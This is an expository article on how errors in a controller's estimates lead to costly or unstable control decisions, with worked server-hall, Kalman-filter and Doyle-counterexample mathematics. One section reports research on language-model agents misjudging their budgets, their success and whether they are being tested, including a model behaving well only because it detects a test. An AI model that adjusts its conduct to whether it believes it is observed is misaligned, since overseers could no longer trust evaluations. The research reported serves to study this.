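# How errors in an AI system's estimates of its operating conditions affect its control decisions

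## From an estimate to an action

Control means using measurement and computation to keep a physical or digital system close to the behaviour its operators want. A thermostat holds a room near a chosen temperature, and an autopilot holds an aircraft on its course. Artificial intelligence has widened the range of things software controls. A learned model may now steer a car or a robot arm. A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, running code or calling other programs, and decides at each step whether to carry on, stop or ask for help.

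All of these systems act on estimates. A thermostat responds to its sensor's reading, which may differ from the temperature of the room. A sound decision rule can therefore produce a bad action when the estimate is wrong. The harm depends on the size and kind of the error, the consequences of estimating too high or too low, and whether the action affects the system's later estimates.

### The loop

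An *operating condition* is a fact about a system's situation that affects which action is best, such as the outside temperature, an aircraft's altitude, or the number of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) that an agent may still use. An *estimate* is the value the system currently holds for an operating condition, and a *forecast* is an estimate of what an operating condition will be later. A *control decision* is an action the system chooses based on its estimates, including stopping, waiting or asking.

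Consider a controller that cools a hall full of computer servers. The forecast heat load for the coming hour is 100 kilowatts (kW), and the errors of such forecasts have a standard deviation of 10 kW. Each kW of surplus cooling costs 1 unit in wasted electricity. Each kW of shortfall costs 9 units, because hot servers slow down or fail. If the controller orders *q* kW of cooling and the load turns out to be *L* kW, then

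- the cost is 1 × (*q* − *L*) when *q* is at least *L*;
- the cost is 9 × (*L* − *q*) when *q* is less than *L*.

In the basic version of the example, the forecast errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero. The controller must choose *q* before anyone knows *L*.

The servers give off heat (the condition), meters and thermometers register it (the measurement), software turns the readings into a forecast (the estimate), the controller picks *q* (the decision), and valves and compressors carry it out (the action). The air in the hall then warms or cools, and the thermometers register the change. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008), a standard textbook, describes this cycle of sensing, computation and actuation as the central concept in control. The arrangement is a *closed loop* because actions change the conditions that the system estimates next. A controller that set the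 cooling from a forecast and used no further temperature readings would run in an open loop.

Errors can enter at nearly every step. Åström and Murray name noise in the sensors and actuators, outside disturbances, and a wrong or incomplete model of how the system responds. In the hall, a power meter may drift, a valve may deliver 94 kW of cooling when the controller orders 100, somebody may leave a door open, or the software may assume that the air warms more slowly than it does. The drifting meter makes the estimate wrong, while the valve makes the action wrong even if the estimate was right. In a closed loop, the valve's shortfall affects the next temperature reading, where it can look like extra heat from the servers.

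Even a thermostat depends on a model of this sort. Åström and Murray point out that a good thermostat turns the heater off before the room reaches its target, because heaters and sensors respond with a delay. The thermostat therefore contains a small forecast, which is wrong if the delay is longer than the designer assumed. Feedback usually makes a system less sensitive to disturbances and faulty parts, but it can also pass sensor noise into the system's actions or set off oscillations that no component would produce alone.

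A controller that detects a problem still has to identify its source. *TRIAGE* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated robot arm with two alarms. One measured how far the sensor readings were from their normal range and triggered a cleaner reading. The other measured how badly a learned model of the arm predicted its next movement and triggered weaker commands, cut by 30 per cent in the default setting. With corrupted sensors and altered physics at the same time, the arm completed 80.4 per cent of its tasks when each alarm triggered only its own remedy, compared with 59.4 per cent when either alarm triggered both remedies and 44.6 per cent with the unmodified controller. When only the physics had changed, applying both remedies did worse than leaving the controller alone in every condition tested. The cleaner readings came from the simulator's exact record of the arm's state,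 which a real robot does not have, so the results are better evidence that locating the fault helps than of how much a factory could expect to gain.

### Ways of acting on an estimate, and ways of judging them

The simplest policy is *certainty equivalence*, which means acting on the best estimate as if it were the true value. In the hall, this means ordering exactly 100 kW. The other extreme is a *fallback action*, whose safety does not depend on the estimate. Running every chiller at full power is a fallback action if the chillers can remove any load the hall can produce. It wastes money, but a forecast error cannot make the hall overheat.

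Anything in between needs some idea of how wrong the estimate might be. An *error bound* is a limit that the error stays within, always or with a stated probability, under stated assumptions. "Within 20 kW of the forecast in 95 per cent of hours, as long as the hall keeps its present servers" is an error bound, and the condition about the servers is part of it.

Errors can also *compound*, growing because each step starts from the previous step's error, as when software forecasts the second hour's load from its own forecast for the first. A closed loop may become unstable, so that a limited disturbance produces an error that grows without limit. The *stability margin* is how far the controlled system can differ from the designer's model before this happens.

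Research on algorithms that use predictions compares a rule's cost with the lowest possible cost, that of a planner who knew the future. The rule's *consistency* is the highest this ratio can be when the forecast is right, and its *robustness* is the highest it can be however wrong the forecast is. A rule with a consistency of 1.2 and a robustness of 3 costs at most 20 per cent more than the best plan when the forecast is exact, and at most three times as much when it is worthless. The ratio needs a lowest cost above zero, so for the server hall the cost would have to include the electricity used for cooling. Control engineers often use "robust" more loosely, for any design that tolerates a wrong model.

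### Conditions outside the system and conditions of the system itself

Some operating conditions, such as weather, altitude and heat load, are external to the controller, while others, such as its remaining budget, its chance of success and whether it is in a test or in real use, concern the controller or its own situation. Engineers of autonomous systems have long considered both kinds. Fraunhofer's *Uncertainty in autonomous systems, part 1* lists five places where uncertainty can occur. One is the environment, and the other four are within the system: its model of the environment, its functions, its goals and its resources.

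There is a theoretical reason to expect a system to make errors when it estimates its own condition. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts a person playing a video game with a robot that is part of the world it acts on. The player is outside the game, can in principle hold all of it in mind, and never has to reason about themselves. The robot is smaller than its environment, so it cannot store an accurate and detailed model of everything, and it must reason about itself with the same limited parts it uses for all its other reasoning. The argument concerns idealised agents and gives no error rates, but it explains why the textbook picture of a controller separate from the process it controls is incomplete.

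"Remaining budget" covers two quantities. One is the number of tokens left under a cap, which software can count. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a language model by itself as having no persistent state or awareness of time, and leaves both to the surrounding program.

That program, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* compares to an operating system, can report the count to the model. In one set-up in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), the agent receives an update after every step on how many tokens it has left and how many the last step used. Models estimate the count less accurately without a counter. *Context Language Models* (2026) compared three models' guesses at the length of the text in their context with its true length. Claude-4.6-Sonnet tended to guess too low. Hints about the count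 improved the guesses, and hints placed closer to the question helped more.

The other quantity is the number of tokens the task still needs. The agent has to forecast this number, because a counter cannot measure work that has not been done yet. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, replayed recorded runs to five models and asked them at each turn how much more the task would take. In all twenty pairings of a model with a type of task, the guesses were more often too low than too high.

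The same difficulty is worse when an agent estimates its own chance of success. An operator who doubts a thermometer can check it against a second one, but an agent's estimate usually comes from the same network that will do the work, so a gap in the network's knowledge can cause errors in both. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested overestimated its success on coding tasks, although most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) asked models to write a multiple-choice question that they would probably get wrong, and nearly all wrote factual questions whose answers they clearly knew.

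It is even harder for an agent to check whether it is being tested. The people who run a test choose everything the agent sees, and a good test resembles real use. Any sign that the situation is real, including an explicit assurance, could be part of the test. The agent also rarely learns afterwards whether it was being tested, so it has little record of past mistakes to learn from.

### Four faults

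The error is the estimate minus the true value. *Bias* is the average error. If the hall's forecasts average 95 kW over hours in which the load averages 100 kW, the bias is −5 kW, and once this is known, the controller can correct for it by adding 5 kW to every forecast. *Spread* is the standard deviation of the error, which no fixed correction can remove. JCGM's *VIM definitions with informative annotations*, an international vocabulary of measurement, likewise has separate entries for measurement bias, random measurement error and measurement uncertainty.

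The spread reported with an estimate can also be wrong. Suppose the hall's forecaster reports a spread of 5 kW when the true spread is 10 kW. Its 95% range will then contain the load only about 67% of the time. The central forecast may be as good as before, but a controller that sizes its safety reserve by the reported spread will keep only half the intended reserve. This forecaster has poor *calibration*, which means that its stated confidence does not match how often its estimates prove right. (In a measurement laboratory, calibration means comparing an instrument with a reference standard.) *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology* suggests a similar problem in laboratories, whose results for the same quantity often seem to disagree because the stated uncertainties are too small.

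A wrong category differs from all of these errors because the condition has no scale on which the estimate could be slightly off. An agent that mistakes a test for real operation, or the reverse, may follow a different rule altogether. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it concludes that actions in a simulation have no consequences. That conclusion does the most damage when the supposed simulation is real. For example, a cooling controller that mistook the live data hall for a replay of old data might try settings that would overheat the servers.

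Current models can tell tests from real use better than chance, but far from reliably. Li and colleagues showed twelve models transcripts of both and asked which were which. They scored each model by the probability that it rates a randomly drawn test transcript as more test-like than a randomly drawn real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, so even the best model would order about one such pair in nine wrongly. The models also relied partly on an irrelevant cue, as they all rated transcripts of real use as more real when Claude models had written the replies. Because the models were asked to make the distinction, the experiment does not show how often they would raise the question unprompted and act on the answer.

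### Random error and missing knowledge

Better information would remove some of a forecaster's error, but some would remain however much the forecaster learned. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with two questions that have the same possible answers: whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may be equally unsure of both, but a dictionary settles only the second. Uncertainty about the coin toss is called aleatoric, and uncertainty about the word's meaning is called epistemic.

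If the controller must set the cooling immediately, it may not matter whether its uncertainty can be reduced, because the probabilities are the same either way. It matters when the controller can wait, take another reading or ask an operator, because those actions help only if they can reduce the uncertainty.

The boundary also depends on what information is available. A spread of 10 kW may look like pure chance when a forecaster uses only the weather and the time of day, but adding the queue of scheduled computing jobs might remove much of it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two groups of data points that overlap when only one feature is measured and separate cleanly when a second is added.

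Collecting more of the same data does not always reduce uncertainty. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small construction in which every training example comes from one setting and the question concerns another. Suppose that a new rack of servers in the hall has only ever idled, and that its idle heat is unrelated to its heat at full load. The controller would learn nothing about full load from years of idle readings, but a great deal from one hour at full load. If a small share η of the readings did come from full load, further readings would help, but the number needed would grow roughly as 1/η. A controller that responds to uncertainty by collecting more ordinary readings can therefore wait a very long time without reducing it.

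*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that researchers should drop the two-way split as their main framework and derive measures of uncertainty from a decision and its losses. This proposal is attractive for a controller because an error of 10 kW in the hall matters only through the prices of 1 and 9.

### Three kinds of evidence

Evidence about how estimation errors lead to wrong actions comes from mathematical proofs, controlled experiments and records of real use. A proof shows what follows from its assumptions, including limits that no controller can exceed, but not whether a given machine meets those assumptions. An experiment can change one estimate while holding the rest of the system fixed, so it is the best way to establish cause and measure the size of the effect, at least for the systems and tasks tested. Accident investigations, such as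 those of a lunar lander, an airliner and a self-driving car, and reports on deployed AI agents show which errors designers and safeguards fail to catch, often in combinations that nobody had thought to test. They are poor evidence of how often an error occurs, because investigators seldom study cases where the same error did no harm.

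## What the mathematics says one wrong estimate costs

The server-hall problem has an exact solution. The forecast is 100 kW, its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 kW, and each kW costs 1 unit if it is surplus and 9 units if it is shortfall. Certainty equivalence leaves an average surplus and an average shortfall of 3.99 kW each, so the average cost is 3.99 × 1 + 3.99 × 9 = 39.9 units.

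### The server hall solved

We can find a better order by working out the effect of one more kW of cooling. The extra kW is wasted and adds 1 unit to the cost if the load is below the order, but saves 9 units if the load is above it. If *F* is the probability that the load is below the order, adding cooling lowers the expected cost as long as 9 × (1 − *F*) is larger than *F*, which is true until *F* reaches 0.9. The best order is therefore the 90th percentile of the load, which is 1.28 standard deviations above the forecast, or 112.8 kW. Its average cost is 17.5 units, less than half the cost of ordering the forecast itself.

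Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must choose how many newspapers to stock before knowing the day's demand. *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* (2012) gives the general rule that if each unit too many costs *h* and each unit too few costs *p*, the best order is the *p*/(*p* + *h*) quantile of demand.

The rule needs the forecast and its spread, and either can be wrong. In each row below the true load still averages 100 kW with a spread of 10 kW.

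| What the controller does | Order (kW) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the right forecast and the right spread | 112.8 | 17.5 |
| Believes the spread is 5 kW | 106.4 | 22.2 |
| Believes the spread is 20 kW | 125.6 | 25.8 |
| Has a forecast 10 kW too high | 122.8 | 23.2 |
| Has a forecast 10 kW too low | 102.8 | 30.2 |
| Orders the forecast and ignores the spread | 100.0 | 39.9 |

A forecast that is 10 kW too low adds 12.7 units to the lowest possible cost, while one that is 10 kW too high adds only 5.7, because a shortfall costs more than a surplus of the same size. The controller in the last row has made no estimation error, yet its cost is higher than that of any of the four that have. It is also the most exposed to a further error. If its forecast were 10 kW too low, it would order 90 kW and its cost would be 98.3 units.

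Certainty equivalence fails here because overshooting and undershooting cost different amounts. If both cost 5 units per kW, the best order would be 100 kW and the lowest achievable cost would be 39.9 units. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) explains which single-number forecast suits each cost function. The mean is best when the cost is the square of the error, the median when it is the absolute error, and some other quantile when overshooting and undershooting have different costs per unit of error. A forecaster that passes on only its best guess has in effect chosen a cost function for the controller, possibly the wrong one. Electricity grid operators have the same problem when they decide how much reserve power to hold, an application that *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) mentions.

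The assumption of a normal distribution matters less than it might seem. *Newsvendor under Ambiguity and Misspecification* (2024) credits Scarf (1958) with the idea of choosing the order that does best in the worst case over all distributions with a given mean and variance. For the hall, this order is 113.3 kW. Its average cost is at most 30 units for any such distribution, and 17.6 units if the distribution is normal. This limit holds only if the mean and variance are right, and according to the same paper, too little data or a shift in demand can make both wrong.

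### When the best estimate is enough

The economist Herbert Simon published an early certainty-equivalence result in 1956, and Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, extended it to several variables. Under certain conditions, a planner who replaces every uncertain quantity with its mean chooses the same first action as a planner who uses the whole distribution. *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* gives the conditions as a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Theil's result covers only the first action, so the planner has to plan again in the next period with whatever has become known by then. A planner who fixed all the later actions at the start would lose the benefit of that information.

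The quadratic cost does most of the work, as one line of algebra shows. Suppose a controller wants *x* + *u* to be near zero, where *x* is the unknown state and *u* the action. Its estimate of *x* has mean *m* and variance *s*². The expected cost is

E[(*x* + *u*)²] = (*m* + *u*)² + *s*².

The uncertainty appears only in the second term, which the action cannot change. It adds *s*² to the expected loss, but the best action is still *u* = −*m*, as if *m* were the true value. With the hall's prices, the best action does depend on the uncertainty.

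With linear dynamics, the property holds over many steps, because the cost of all later steps is also a quadratic function of the present state. The third condition is that the noise is Gaussian (normal) and additive, meaning it is a separate term that does not multiply the state or the action. Control engineers call this combination the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem. In this problem, certainty equivalence is optimal among all rules, including nonlinear ones, provided the estimate is the mean of the state given everything the controller has observed.

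### A worked case with a noisy sensor

The smallest useful example has one state, one action and one source of disturbance:

*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) + *u*(*t*) + *w*(*t*).

Here *x* could be the hall's deviation from its target temperature, *u* the correction and *w* a random disturbance with mean 0 and variance 1. The penalty at each step is *x*² + *u*².

Suppose first that the controller sees *x* exactly. Apart from a constant, the cost of continuing from *x* has the form *Px*². The best action minimises *x*² + *u*² + *P*(*x* + *u*)², which gives *u* = −*x* × *P*/(1 + *P*). Substituting this action back gives *P*² = *P* + 1, so *P* is 1.618. The controller therefore cancels 61.8 per cent of the deviation at each step, a feedback gain of 0.618. Cancelling all of it would raise the total cost because of the extra control effort. Each new disturbance adds *P* times its variance to the cost,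 so the average cost is 1.618 per step, the lowest any controller can achieve in this system.

Now let the controller see only a reading *y* = *x* + *v*, where the sensor noise *v* has mean 0 and variance *V*. The Kalman filter, named after the engineer Rudolf Kalman, turns the readings into the best estimate. It repeats four steps:

1. It predicts the new state by adding the last action to the last estimate. The disturbance is unknown, so the error variance grows by 1, to a value *M*.
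2. It takes the new reading and subtracts the prediction from it. The difference is the only new information in the reading.
3. It works out how far to trust that difference. The weight is *M*/(*M* + *V*), close to 1 for a good sensor and close to 0 for a bad one.
4. It moves the prediction by that fraction of the difference. The error variance falls to *MV*/(*M* + *V*), and the cycle starts again.

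The variances soon settle. With *V* = 4, they are 2.56 before each reading and 1.56 after it, and the weight is 0.39. If the filter predicts 3 and the sensor reads 5, the new estimate is 3 + 0.39 × 2 = 3.78. The controller multiplies this by 0.618, as before, and applies a correction of −2.34.

The gain stays at 0.618 because of the *separation principle*. One engineer can design the filter from the dynamics and the noise without knowing the cost function, while another designs the feedback rule from the dynamics and the cost function without knowing the sensor, and the two halves together form the optimal controller. This works because the prediction accounts exactly for the controller's own action, so the action does not affect the size of the estimation error.

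The total cost splits in the same way. The control part is 1.618, which would remain even with perfect sensing. The estimation part is the variance of the estimation error times a factor that depends only on the dynamics and the costs. In this example the factor, (1 + *P*) × 0.618², is exactly 1.

- With a sensor variance of 1, the error variance is 0.618 and the total cost is 2.236.
- With a sensor variance of 4, the error variance is 1.562 and the total cost is 3.18.

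These figures assume that the controller can use a reading at once. If each reading arrives one step late, both totals rise by 1.

The split also shows that in this system each unit of mean squared error (the variance of the error plus the square of its bias) adds one unit of cost, whatever produced the error. A controller that skipped the filter and acted on the raw readings of the poorer sensor would have a cost of 1.618 + 4 = 5.62, compared with 3.18 with the filter. Both controllers treat their estimate as the truth, and they differ only in how good that estimate is. The filter does not remove a constant sensor bias. In the long run the whole bias passes into the estimate, so a bias of 2 adds 4 units of cost even when the filter has every variance right.

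A filter can also assume the wrong variance for its sensor noise. If it assumes 1 when the true value is 4, it puts too much weight on each reading, and the cost rises from 3.18 to 3.58. This increase is modest, but the filter also reports an error variance of 0.62 when the true figure is 1.96. The false report does no further harm in this example because the controller never uses it, but it would do harm in the server hall, where the size of the reserve depends on the spread.

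### Errors in the model

So far we have assumed that the controller has an exact model of its system. In practice, engineers fit a model to data. Certainty equivalence means designing the controller as if that model were exact. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) proved in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that, for linear systems with quadratic cost, the extra cost of doing this grows with the square of the model error if the error is small enough. Halving such an error therefore cuts the extra cost to about a quarter.

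The scalar example with perfect sensing shows the law and its limits. Suppose the designer overestimates how strongly actions affect the state and so chooses too small a gain.

| Believed effect of an action (true effect = 1) | Resulting gain | Average cost | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.618 | 1.618 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.667 | 0.049 |
| 2.1 | 0.4 | 1.81 | 0.19 |
| 4.8 | 0.2 | 2.89 | 1.27 |

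A model that is wrong by half raises the cost by only 3 per cent. Mania and colleagues use an exact formula for the extra cost of a wrong gain, which they take from earlier work. In this example it is

2.618 × (variance of *x* under the wrong gain) × (gain − 0.618)².

The last factor is the square law. The middle factor explains why the extra cost grows faster than the squared gain error when errors are large: a weaker controller lets the state deviate further, so each further reduction in the gain acts on larger deviations. As the gain falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the squared gain error grows about 12.5-fold, while the extra cost grows 26-fold. At a gain of 0, the loop is unstable and the average cost is unbounded.

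The extra cost grows with the square of a small error because any smooth cost curve is flat at its lowest point. Small errors therefore add little cost only if the controller would have been close to optimal without them. In the server hall, a controller that orders the right percentile meets this condition. A forecast 1 kW too low then adds 0.09 units of cost, and one 2 kW too low adds 0.38, about four times as much. A controller that orders the bare forecast is on a sloped part of the curve, where the first kW of error already adds about 4 units.

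How small is "small enough"? Mania and colleagues put an upper limit on the extra cost, and their theorem applies only while that limit is below the variance of the process noise. For the scalar example the limit works out at

200 × Γ⁹ × *f*² / (1 − γ²).

Here *f* is a bound on the errors in the model's coefficients and in *P*. Γ is one plus whichever is largest among the true coefficients, *P* and the gain, which makes it 2.618, and γ is the fraction of a deviation that remains after one step of optimal control, 0.382. The limit is then about 1.35 million times *f*², which is below 1 only if *f* is smaller than about 0.0009. In the table, the square law holds roughly for errors hundreds of times larger, so the condition is sufficient but far from necessary, and it is not an estimate of how much error a real controller can tolerate.

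The more recent *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) tightens a related bound on the extra cost, but its supporting lemma still requires a parameter error of at most 1/(256 × ‖*P*‖⁵). In the scalar example, that limit is about 0.00035.

No single threshold for tolerable error can apply to every system. Mania and colleagues explain why with the example of a system on which actions have a tiny effect, ε. In a model with an error of only ε, actions might have no effect at all, and then no stabilising controller can be computed from the model. The tolerable error therefore depends on the true system, which the designer does not know.

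The main argument for a more cautious design is that its guarantee can cover larger model errors. Dean and colleagues had earlier proposed a controller that explicitly allows for model error. The bound on its extra cost grows in proportion to the error, so for small errors it is worse than the bound for certainty equivalence, which grows with the square of the error. Model error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so ten times as much data cuts the bound for certainty equivalence to a tenth and the bound for the cautious controller to about a third. Mania and colleagues conclude that certainty equivalence is better once the model is good, and that robustness is important when uncertainty is moderate. They also extend the square law to systems with noisy sensors, where the designer builds the Kalman filter from the same wrong model.

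### Outside the exact conditions

Few real systems are linear with quadratic costs. Messerer, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2024), in *Fourth-order suboptimality of nominal model predictive control in the presence of uncertainty*, studied controllers that measure the state exactly, plan as if there will be no further disturbances, and replan at every step. For smooth problems without constraints, the loss from ignoring the disturbances grows with the fourth power of their standard deviation. This is because the error in the chosen action is proportional to the variance, and the loss grows with the square of that error. When the noise is small, halving its standard deviation therefore cuts the loss to about a sixteenth. This helps explain why engineers get good results from a method that ignores uncertainty.

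The result may fail when the state must stay within limits, as the same paper shows in a numerical example. It also holds only for smooth costs, but the server hall's cost has a kink where surplus turns into shortfall. In that case, the loss from certainty equivalence is 2.23 units for every kW of spread, so halving the spread only halves the loss.

*Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider class of systems, including nonlinear ones that the controller observes only in part. Its bound on the loss depends on the average distance between the estimate and the true state, for the worst possible history of observations, and on how quickly costs and dynamics change with the state. Because the bound is so general, it is loose. For the hall, it allows a loss of about 144 units, while the actual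 loss is about 22. This calculation cuts off the extreme tails of the load because the theorem needs bounded costs.

The same paper describes a failure that no improvement in the estimate would fix. Suppose a controller can take a measurement that reveals the true state, but at a penalty. A certainty-equivalent controller will never take it, because it already treats its estimate as the truth. In control theory, an action has a *dual effect* when it changes both the state and what the controller will know later. Actions have no dual effect in the standard LQG problem, because the filter's error variance is the same whatever the controller does.

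In 1974 Bar-Shalom and Tse argued that certainty equivalence is optimal exactly when there is no dual effect. Derpich and Yüksel later found a mistake in one half of the proof and gave a counterexample in which actions do affect the estimation error and certainty equivalence is still optimal. *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026) works out when this can happen in a very simple case. The controller applies an input *u* and observes θ*u* plus noise of variance 1, where θ is an unknown constant. If the controller's uncertainty about θ has variance *P* before the observation, it has variance *P*/(1 + *Pu*²) afterwards. Starting from *P* = 1, an input of 1 halves the variance, an input of 0.1 lowers it by 1 per cent, and an input of 0 leaves it unchanged.

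Larger inputs thus always give the controller more information. Certainty equivalence is nevertheless the best choice for the current step if the expected future cost is the same however much the controller learns. A future cost equal to the squared estimate plus the estimate's variance has this property. Learning reduces the variance but also moves the estimate, which on average raises its square by the same amount. Wang and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the costs with this property are the solutions of a heat equation. Their result covers one step at a time and does not establish that certainty equivalence is optimal over a whole run.

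How much can the dual effect cost? Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations*, answer this for a scalar system whose sensor responds to the state multiplied by the action, so that a small action gives a faint signal. When the estimate is near zero, the certainty-equivalent controller does almost nothing, its next reading is almost pure noise, and the estimate tends to stay near zero while the true state drifts. The outcome depends on a number *q*, which measures how much the controller learns from the actions it would take anyway:

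- If *q* is small enough, no controller beats a plan fixed in advance by more than a constant amount, however long the run.
- If *q* is large enough, certainty equivalence gains an advantage over the fixed plan that grows in proportion to the length of the run.
- In a range between these, the optimal controller's advantage grows with the length of the run and the certainty-equivalent controller's does not.

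In the intermediate range, a controller gains a growing advantage over certainty equivalence by occasionally taking a larger action than it needs, purely to get a clear reading. The theorems give growth rates but not typical sizes. They show that the loss from certainty equivalence can accumulate without limit even with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise.

This can also arise without an action-dependent signal. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) describes a sensor that is more accurate in some states than in others, so moving the system also changes how well the controller can observe it. The paper contrasts this case with an older counterexample by Witsenhausen, in which two controllers act on different information and cannot share it. In that counterexample, linear rules can be strictly suboptimal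 even though the system is linear, the cost is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian.

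## How feedback can turn a small error into instability

A wrong estimate can make a closed loop unstable, which is worse than reducing its performance. If each pass through the loop leaves the system further from its target than the last, an error that would do little harm once can grow until the system reaches a power limit or breaks down.

### A reading that is one step old

Take the server hall without any noise. Let *x* be its deviation from the target temperature and *k* the share of the deviation that the controller removes at each step:

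*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) − *k* *x*(*t*).

Each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − *k*, so the deviation shrinks toward zero for any gain *k* between 0 and 2. When *k* is between 1 and 2, the controller overshoots, but by less each time.

Now suppose that the thermometer reports one step late and the controller takes the reading for a current one:

*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) − *k* *x*(*t*−1).

The loop is now stable only for gains between 0 and 1. The table shows both loops with *k* = 1.2, starting from a hall that has been 1 degree too warm for two steps.

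| Step | Deviation, reading on time | Deviation, reading one step late |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.04 | −1.40 |
| 3 | −0.01 | −1.16 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 1.91 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 1.29 |
| 7 | 0.00 | −1.01 |
| 8 | 0.00 | −2.55 |

After step 1, the hall is already 0.2 degrees too cold, but the controller still has the old reading of 1 degree too warm, so it cools the hall by another 1.2 degrees. From then on, each swing is roughly 30 per cent larger than the last.

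The limit of 1 comes from trying a solution of the form *x*(*t*) = *z*^*t*, which requires *z*² − *z* + *k* = 0. The two roots multiply to *k*. For positive gains up to 1/4, both roots lie between 0 and 1, so the deviation shrinks. When *k* is above 1/4, the roots are a complex pair, each of size √*k*, so the deviation shrinks only if *k* is below 1. With *k* = 1.2, the swings grow by a factor of 1.095 per step.

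When a reading is *n* steps late, the gain must be below 2 cos(*n*π/(2*n*+1)) for the control loop to be stable. Matsunaga quotes this general limit, due to Levin and May and to Kuruklis, in *The asymptotic stability of x(n+1) − x(n) + Ax(n−k) = 0*. The limit is 0.618 for two steps, 0.445 for three and 0.149 for ten. The gain that was optimal in the earlier worked case, with a perfect sensor and current readings, is exactly the two-step limit, so the same controller would be on the edge of instability if its readings were two steps old.

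Every reading in this example is accurate, but the controller uses the wrong age for it. If it used the correct age, it could add the effect of its actions since the reading and calculate the present temperature. The loop would then be stable again for all gains below 2.

### Doyle's counterexample

An error much smaller than a missed delay can also make a control loop unstable. Safonov and Athans showed in the 1970s that a linear-quadratic controller that measures the whole state is guaranteed to keep the loop stable even if its actions have half the effect the designer expected, or many times that effect. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that there is no such guarantee when a Kalman filter has to estimate the state.

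Doyle's example has two states and runs in continuous time:

- d*x*₁/d*t* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *w*
- d*x*₂/d*t* = *x*₂ + *u* + *w*
- *y* = *x*₁ + *v*

Without control, both states grow without bound. The controller receives only *y*, a noisy reading of the first state. The disturbance *w* has intensity σ, the sensor noise *v* has intensity 1, and the penalty is *q*(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² + *u*². Tu (2017) derives the optimal action, which is −*f* times the sum of the two estimated states, with *f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*). The optimal filter corrects both estimates by *d* times the difference between the reading and its predicted value, with *d* = 2 + √(4 + σ).

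Suppose that the actuator in fact delivers *m* times the action the controller orders, while the filter assumes *m* = 1. The two true states and the two estimates together form a system whose motions grow or decay as *e*^(λ*t*), where λ solves

λ⁴ + (*d* + *f* − 4)λ³ + (6 − 2*d* − 2*f* + *df*)λ² + (*d* + *f* − 4 + 2(*m* − 1)*df*)λ + 1 + (1 − *m*)*df* = 0.

The loop can be stable only if every coefficient is positive. The actuator strength *m* appears in the last two, which gives two conditions:

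- *m* < 1 + 1/(*df*)
- *m* > 1 − (*d* + *f* − 4)/(2*df*)

The first is the true upper limit in the cases below. The second is necessary but not sufficient, so the lower limits in the table come from the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, the complete stability test for a fourth-degree equation.

| *q* and σ | Gains *f* and *d* | Tolerated excess in actuator strength | Tolerated shortfall | Tolerated shortfall if the controller sees both states |
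|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.24 | 5.6% | 7.9% | 53% |
| 100 | 12.2 | 0.67% | 6.2% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 102 | 0.0096% | 0.95% | 98% |

A larger *q* penalizes deviations more heavily relative to control effort, and a larger σ makes the filter follow its sensor more closely, so both make the design more aggressive. With both states measured, a more aggressive design tolerates more error, and *m* has no upper limit. With the filter in the loop, the tolerance is much smaller, and the tolerated excess shrinks as the product of the two gains grows. Doyle remarked that engineers had often treated these two adjustments as ways to improve a design. Even as *q* and σ go to zero, the tolerated excess rises only to 6.25 per cent.

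If the actuator is stronger than the filter assumes, the filter's prediction leaves out a part (*m* − 1)*u* of each action. The filter attributes the unexplained movement to the state and corrects its estimates with gain *d*. The controller responds to those estimates with gain *f*, so the product *df* is the combined gain of the two steps. When *q* and σ are 1 and the actuator is 10 per cent too strong, the deviation doubles about every 7.6 units of time.

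Digital controllers have the same problem. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) gives a discrete-time version of Doyle's example whose optimal controller tolerates an excess of 0.07 per cent and a shortfall of 2 per cent. Doyle denied that the problem arises because the plant (the system under control) is unstable on its own, and *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) gives an example with a stable plant where the control loop also becomes arbitrarily fragile as the design grows more aggressive.

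### Why the separation principle still holds

None of this contradicts the separation principle. When *m* = 1, the fourth-degree expression splits into two factors,

(λ² + (*f* − 2)λ + 1) × (λ² + (*d* − 2)λ + 1).

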